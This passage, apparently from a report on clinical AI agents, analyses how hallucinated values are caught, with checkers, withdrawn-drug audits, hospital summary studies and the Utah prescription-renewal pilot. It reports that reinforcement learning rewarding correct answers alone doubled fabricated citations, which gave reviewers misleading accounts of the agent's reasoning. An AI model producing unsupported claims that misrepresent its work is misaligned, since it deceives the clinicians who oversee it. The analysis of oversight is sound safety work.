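Checking every step can catch the invented eGFR before the dose calculator uses it, but it can also raise many false alarms or take too much of a doctor's time. If each step of a 27-step task had a 2% chance of error, a checker that caught 90% of errors but also flagged 5% of correct steps would, on average, catch about 0.5 errors per task and raise 1.3 false alarms. Nearly three in four of its alarms would be false. A doctor who spent half a minute checking each step would need more than 13 minutes for a task that was supposed to save time. Checks on every step therefore have to be automatic and raise very few false alarms.

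A hospital could instead require a doctor's approval before each write action. The doctor then makes only a few decisions, all before anything happens to the patient. But the false value may have entered 20 steps earlier and be hard to trace.

Reviewing only the finished work takes the least attention, and may be enough for a document that stays a draft until someone signs it. The medical information service epocrates describes a pilot at Stanford in which a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted hospital summaries, refined them and checked them for hallucinations. The tool linked every statement to the note it came from, then emailed the drafts overnight to hospital doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. An agent that places orders as it works can't rely on a review at the end, because a nurse might already have given a drug it ordered.

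Links to sources make an invented value easier to spot, because an eGFR of 85 that nobody measured has no source. They help much less when an agent picks its evidence selectively. In the Addison's disease case from PhysicianBench, every link would have led to a genuine result, but the doctor would still have had to think of the aldosterone test that the agent left out.

#### What the tool log can reveal

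Some checks need no medical judgment, such as whether a tool call includes every required field. In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited their own entry in a contest on drug treatment. Their agent planned, called tools such as drug-label databases, and then verified its work. It answered 69.6% of the hidden test questions correctly. The logs for 2,079 questions contained 342,515 tool calls that failed because a required field was missing, about 165 per question.

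Software can reject all of those calls automatically, and a simple count of them would show that something had gone badly wrong. But someone who reads only the final explanation might never find out. Demirhan and colleagues recommend validating calls before they run and monitoring the tools' output as closely as the answers. A similar program in a hospital could hold back any dose order not preceded by a successful eGFR request.

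They also recommend asking the same question twice. In the contest data, the agent gave a different answer letter the second time on 154 of 155 repeated questions, which they call extreme instability. Instability alone can't explain this, because even random guessing among four options would produce the same letter about a quarter of the time. If the agent was right on 69.6% of both the originals and the repeats, and the correct letter hadn't changed, at least 39% of the pairs would have matched. The repeats probably listed different options or the same options in another order, so a consistency check should compare the drugs the agent chose rather than the letters.

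### An audit for withdrawn drugs

A second model, or a second copy of the same one, can also check an answer before anyone sees it. Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, built such a system to stop models from recommending drugs that regulators have withdrawn. It works as follows:

1. A router decides whether the question is medical. If it isn't, a general chat agent answers it.
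2. A clinical agent proposes a treatment.
3. An extractor picks out the drug and the condition.
4. An auditor searches the web for bans, withdrawals and safety alerts.
5. If the auditor finds a problem, the clinical agent tries again without that drug, up to three times. If no safe option remains, the system declines to answer.

The test had 103 multiple-choice questions. In each, the most plausible answer was a drug that had been withdrawn, banned, or given a regulator's most serious warning. One such drug was rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of cardiovascular risks. The table gives the error rate in per cent.

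| Model | Alone | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99.03 | 37.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.06 | 38.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.17 | 40.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.29 | 35.92 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 99.03 | 35.92 |

The abstract reports a reduction of about 53%, which matches GPT-OSS-120B's drop in percentage points, the smallest of any model. In relative terms, the average error rate fell by about 61%.

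This is a large improvement, but as with LongHalt, a system could get a perfect score by refusing every question. None of the questions had a safe drug as its intended answer, so the test can't measure how often the auditor would block a good treatment. Refusing may also have been the wrong answer to some questions, because doctors still prescribe many drugs that carry the most serious warning.

#### Do the checkers share the agent's mistakes?

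Suppose two checks miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of an agent's errors. If they miss errors independently, a share $m_1 m_2$ gets past both, so two checks that each miss 20% let through 4%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share can rise as high as the smaller of $m_1$ and $m_2$. In this example that is 20%, the same as with one check alone.

*Trust but Verify* uses one model for every role, so the auditor is likely to share the clinical agent's blind spots. A model that treats rofecoxib as a normal painkiller will probably approve it when asked only for a second opinion. The auditor's advantage is its search results, which the clinical agent lacked. Osama and colleagues did not run the audit without the search, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the search.

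With the audit, all five models still had error rates between 36% and 41%, although the largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the models' own knowledge set the limit, the larger ones should have done better. A cause common to all five is more likely, such as searches that returned nothing useful or drugs that were in fact still on sale. Technical faults may also have contributed, since 14% to 26% of calls to the agents failed.

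Finding the right evidence is also not enough to prevent errors. In a separate demonstration, GPT-5.3 found that a drug had been withdrawn, mentioned this in its reply and recommended the drug anyway. The audit's loop has a rule that blocks such an answer, whereas a chat model with web search can still give an answer that contradicts its search results. The OpenManus filter, which used the same model as the agent and had no outside source, also missed some fabrications.

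For the antibiotic, the most independent check would be an ordinary program that fetches the latest eGFR from the laboratory system, without relying on the agent's account of the patient, and compares it with the value used to choose the dose. But someone has to write such a rule for each kind of order, and few clinical decisions depend on a single number.

### Training an agent to support its claims

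Reviewers rely on the reasons an agent gives, and training can make those reasons worse while the answers improve. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a small agent to search guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, then give an answer with a list of cited claims. They first had it imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses to a question and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely.

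| Training | Correct answers (%) | Fabricated claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers with supported claims | 75.1 | 4.7 |

A claim counted as fabricated if it had no citation or if the cited text didn't support it, so some of these claims may have been true, but they would still mislead a reviewer. In an example from the paper, an agent recommends the right heart drug but writes that it cut events by 38%, when the figure in the trial was 14%. A doctor who believes the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely.

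The reward that fixed the problem was

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another model scores how well each claim's citation supports it, from 0 to 1. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of those scores; otherwise it is −0.5. The other two terms reward relevant searches and penalise a large number of searches. A correct answer with relevant searches and claims that average 0.9 earns 1.65 before the penalty for searching. With one unsupported claim, the same answer earns −0.05, because it loses all credit for being correct. Fabrication rose to 12.8% when the researchers kept the reward for support but gave credit for correct answers even when some claims were unsupported.

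Replacing the retrieved texts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in the agent trained to support its claims, but by only 5 points in the one rewarded for correct answers alone. The second agent had mostly been answering from memory, so its citations gave a false impression of how it reached its answers.

The method doesn't need a separate checker while the agent is in use, and each query takes about 8 seconds. The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters. The effect held at 14 billion, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it in a model close to the size of the leading ones. GPT-4o fabricated 8.8% of its claims in the same search set-up without this training. The questions came from public medical tests, so the agent never had to read a patient's chart or place an order. The reward also doesn't penalise a claim that has a good citation but leaves out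 an important caveat.

### Does a doctor's approval make an agent as safe as a chat model?

Requiring a doctor to approve an agent's order restores the pause before anything happens to the patient, which is the main protection a chat model offers. The trials of wrong advice show that this protection is incomplete. A doctor approving an agent's order also often has less information to judge it by than one who asked a chat model a question.

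In the antibiotic example, nothing on the approval screen looks wrong, because the order and the note agree. The missing lookup shows only in the transcript, and even models that read a whole transcript usually fail to find the faulty step. If the agent summarises its own work, the summary will probably repeat the figure of 85. A doctor working through a queue of orders may not know the patient, unlike one who asks a chat model about a particular patient's dose.

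*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes they increase trust in wrong advice. Both findings suggest that $m$ will be higher for a long trajectory than for a short chat answer, even with the same doctor and the same false statement.

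An approval screen could reverse this if software fetched the real eGFR of 28 and displayed it next to the dose. The doctor would then have better protection than a chat reply offers. Hospitals could make agents safer than chat in this way for errors they know to look for, but catching a wrong diagnosis based on genuine results would be much harder.

An experiment could measure the difference directly by giving doctors the same patients and the same false eGFR in three forms: a chat reply, an agent's order awaiting approval, and the same order with the laboratory result beside it. For each form, researchers would record how many wrong doses the doctors let through, how many correct ones they cancelled and how long each decision took. Most of the orders would have to be correct, as they are in a hospital, because doctors who expect an error in every case will check more carefully than they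 do at work.

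## Evidence from hospitals and incident reports

Researchers knew where the errors were in the trials of wrong advice, but in ordinary care someone has to find them. Hospitals have mostly looked for errors in documentation tools, which draft or summarise text for a clinician to use. There is very little evidence on agents that place orders for real patients.

### False statements in working summaries

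Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a summarising tool inside Epic's record software, in a health system with seven hospitals. They split 671 summaries into 40,452 single facts, which they call atomic content units, and reported that 11.79% of these facts were hallucinated. The average summary therefore had about 60 facts, of which about seven were hallucinated. Readers of Yesil Science's summary of the study, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), might think the rate means that only one summary in eight contained a hallucination.

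A program made these judgments. The researchers developed it on 30 other summaries and compared it with physicians on five more, where they disagreed on nine of 295 facts (96.95% agreement). If the program was equally accurate on the rest, the true rate could be from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or misses. But five summaries are weak evidence for that assumption.

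Even 9% is far above the 1.47% of sentences that Asgari and colleagues found in model-written consultation notes. The gap would be wider if both rates were counted per sentence, because a sentence often contains several facts. If errors were independent, a rate of 11.79% per fact would put a hallucination in about 31% of sentences with three facts. The tasks also differ, because each of Asgari's notes summarised one conversation, whereas a hospital chart combines notes by many people over days or weeks. Clinical agents usually have to work from such charts.

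IP Insights used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so this isn't an error in itself, but it makes any claim that something is absent from the chart unsafe. When clinicians or researchers regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. This seems to show too much trust, given about seven flagged facts per summary, although Yesil Science treats it as a sign of distrust.

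At a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto, the most common problem was outdated information. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, compared 11 randomly chosen drafts with the medical records and found 19 hallucinations. They rated 10 as major, meaning they could cause problems in the patient's care if left uncorrected.

| Type of hallucination | Number | Major |
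|---|---|---|
| Contextual, mostly an outdated value given as current | 12 | 5 |
| Fabrication, such as an illness that the patient did not have | 6 | 5 |
| False causal link | 1 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 drafts contained at least one error. Two patients weakened by long inactivity accounted for eight of the 19 hallucinations, so another sample of 11 could easily have produced a different total.

Outdated values would be a particular problem for automatic checks on a clinical agent. If the eGFR of 85 in the kidney example were a genuine result from two years ago, a link to the source would lead to a real laboratory report, and a program that only confirmed that the agent had requested an eGFR would let the order through. To catch the error, the program would also have to compare the date of the result with the date of the order.

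In Kyoto, therapists corrected every draft before it became final. The median time per summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, including the corrections. But Nakano and Imura counted errors only in the drafts, so their study can't show how many remained in the final summaries.

Some hospital evidence is more favourable. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital and found no significant difference in correctness. Doctors' summaries also contain errors, and the Kyoto study had no human-written summaries for comparison. However, the two Dutch reviewers both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. The hospital had not yet put the tool into routine use.

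The Stanford pilot, which gave hospital doctors optional overnight drafts, took place in live care. It ran for 10 weeks with 11 doctors, and the researchers concluded that such tools may enter care "with minimal safety risk", according to epocrates. The abstract *MedAgentBrief* lists the main outcome as the potential for harm reported by physicians, so an error they overlooked would not count. TechTarget reports that the researchers considered the tool's many omissions its biggest remaining problem.

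Hospitals are already using language models while these questions remain open. A London hospital trust has used one to help write discharge letters since August 2025, and the health service plans to offer the tool nationally. Two doctors' organisations have called for more evidence that it is safe before the national rollout, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*.

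### From a false summary to a screening letter

A false statement can lead to an action even when the tool that produced it can't act. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London case involving Annie, an Anima Health tool that processes documents sent to a general practice and suggests a summary and codes for the patient's record.

1. A healthy man in his mid-20s went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.
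2. Around the same time, Annie generated a summary for his record that didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and likely angina, type 2 diabetes, and several drugs with their doses. The source was a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".
3. A staff member who prepares such summaries noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version.
4. The man received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the diabetes entry.
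5. He assumed that the letter was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together.
6. He requested his full records and traced the diagnosis to an entry labelled "generated by Annie AI".

A health service representative called this a one-off human error. Another employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The second view seems more useful for preventing another case, because a practice that processes thousands of documents will sometimes have a distracted reviewer.

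The staff member's slip also shows that $m$, the share of errors that get past a reader, should include errors that the reader noticed but failed to remove. An experiment in which doctors only point out mistakes would miss these.

The case supports two parts of the argument about agents, because a false statement entered the record and someone apparently acted on it. But a person read the summary before it entered the record, and Annie could not send the letter. A doctor who pasted a chat model's reply into the chart could have started the same chain of events. The case is therefore better evidence that false records are dangerous than that agents differ from chat models.

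Catching the error depended on luck, because the diagnosis was implausible for a healthy young man, he had a blood test the next day, and the nurse asked about it. An older patient might have gone to the screening, which would have done little harm. But the same entry also falsely listed heart disease and medication, which could have misled a doctor in an emergency. A program could have flagged the fictitious hospital by checking its name against a directory, but it would have had more trouble catching the same false diagnoses under a real hospital's name.

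### Google's health assistants

In a *Nature* study reported by Diaz (2026) in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, Google's personal health agent did better than its general model, Gemini, on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of summaries. The better performance is some evidence against the idea that turning a model into an agent makes it worse. Comparing their safety would require Gemini's rate on the same summaries.

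*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes what is probably an earlier version. One sub-agent analyses data from wearable devices, another answers medical questions, and a third coaches the user towards health goals. The service is for people interested in their own health data, not for treating hospital patients. A "safety gap" also isn't necessarily a hallucination, since advice can be unsafe if it leaves something out. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how often false statements reach patients.

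Google has tested a different system, AMIE, on real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six conversations. Schaekermann (2026) describes the same study for Google, whose parent company funded it, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

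There were no stops in 98 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group. It tested AMIE as a closely supervised chat system that talked to patients, so a mistake could not become an order without a doctor.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The best-documented move towards letting an agent act alone is in Utah, where an agent made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. State and federal laws don't ordinarily allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

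Under the arrangement described in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state won't enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. Doctronic's agent can renew 192 drugs. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, and it automatically escalates some cases to a physician.

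A renewal is a write action with narrow limits. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug, the agent can renew it only for 30, 60 or 90 days, and injections are excluded. Under these rules, a hallucination can't easily introduce a new drug, but it can still keep a patient on one that has become unsafe, for example because their kidneys have failed since the last prescription.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. Converted to 100 requests, they look like this:

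| Agent's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the agent | 4 |
| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Physician considered this overly cautious | 9 |

The agent mostly erred toward caution. But Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its decisions, and the rule for counting agreement favours the agent. The published 97% is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated, so could not object to renewals the first had approved. If both had reviewed every case, they would have both approved at most 91%.

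The physicians judged each renewal by the information the agent had gathered, which is a more serious problem for measuring hallucination. If the agent misreported a patient's answer or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the renewal could look reasonable. Finding these errors requires an independent source, such as the patient's existing record.

Utah has considered making access to that record a condition of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair, since a doctor may also renew a drug without the full chart. A more informative test would be to retrieve the records for a sample of patients and count the renewals a doctor would have refused after reading them.

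Medical Economics (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board demanded an immediate shutdown of the pilot in April, warning that automated renewals bypass critical safeguards. Officials kept the pilot running, later formed a working group with the board, and have started an independent review of the results.

In the next phase, Doctronic will check only 10% of cases, and after that it will take random samples. If one in 1,000 renewals were dangerous, 10,000 renewals would include about ten dangerous ones, and a 10% sample would have a 35% chance of missing them all ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). Even if none of the first 250 patients came to harm, the true rate of harm could be above 1%.

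*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah's programme now also includes pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Doctronic's figures are still the only substantial published safety results from an agent close to prescribing on its own. They come from a period when physicians were still reviewing the agent's decisions, and they measure agreement, not hallucination or harm. No error rates appear to have been published for agents that start new drugs, change doses or order tests on real patients.

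### How much error practitioners will accept

Practitioners' accounts help explain the shortage. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held between August and December 2025, with 20 people who build, study or use healthcare AI in the United States. Nearly all described systems under constant human oversight, and one researcher called them "0% autonomous". This description is already slightly out of date because Utah announced its pilot the month after the interviews ended, although physicians still reviewed the pilot's first cases.

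The people interviewed had no single limit for acceptable error. A professor of medicine thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. In the theoretical model, primary care has a higher $r$ and a lower $a$ than emergency care.

Some errors may leave no time for recovery. A doctoral student in digital health said that omitting the milligram amount of a drug is "immediately dangerous". The head of a healthcare AI company was more worried about slow damage. He expected that, with enough patients, software that wrote their histories straight into permanent records without review would make terrible mistakes.

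Inconsistent answers also reduced trust. When the professor asked a multi-agent system which clinical trials a patient could join, it sometimes returned four trials and sometimes none. Developers have responded to these concerns by concentrating on billing, insurance approvals and documentation, where mistakes seem less likely to hurt anyone. This is sensible, but hospitals therefore gain the most experience with the tools that provide the least evidence about wrong orders.

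Neither the 20 interviews nor the survey of 70 clinicians can establish how often errors happen. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues recruited partly through referrals, and only a few of the 20 interviewees were mainly clinical users. They also cite two findings that bear more directly on agents. In one experiment, medical agents that rarely hallucinated alone did so at rates approaching 14% in a pipeline, because errors in earlier parts led later parts to fabricate information. A review of published agent evaluations found that 83% measured technical correctness but only 5% tracked behaviour over time, which is needed to find out how long a false entry remains in a chart.

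### Why incident reports give no rates

Hospitals can also learn from incident reports, in which staff describe something that went wrong or nearly did. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

A good incident report can reveal a type of failure that no benchmark tests for. Few researchers testing a summariser would have thought to simulate someone correcting a summary and then saving the wrong version. Several reports about the same product can show that a fault recurs. A hospital can also act on a single serious report without knowing how common the problem is.

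The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of errors, however. If hospitals use a tool $N$ times, a harmful error occurs in a share $h$ of uses, someone notices a share $d$ of those errors and reports a share $q$ of the ones they notice, the expected number of reports is

$$R = N \times h \times d \times q$$

Suppose a million uses lead to 40 reports. There could have been 1,000 harmful errors, of which staff noticed 20% and reported 20% of those, or 200, of which they noticed half and reported 40% of those. We can't tell which from the reports alone, and usually nobody counts the number of uses, $N$, either. A hospital that trains its staff to recognise AI errors may receive more reports while its patients become safer.

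Incident reports will also tend to miss the errors that matter most here, because people can't report a hallucination they haven't recognised. If the patient in the kidney example became ill, doctors might blame the weak kidneys or the infection.

Comparing agents with chat models this way would be even less reliable. A hospital agent leaves tool calls, orders and an edit history that an investigator can examine. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when a chat model harms someone at home, no record exists outside the company's platform and the user has no channel to report it. Agents could therefore account for most of the reports even if chat models caused most of the harm.

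To estimate an error rate, a hospital would have to check a random sample of all the agent's tasks, including those that seemed to go well, against the original records. Incident reports would still help it decide what to look for. The London patient could trace his false diagnosis because the entry carried Annie's name, so hospitals should at least label what an agent writes and keep the transcript that led to each order.
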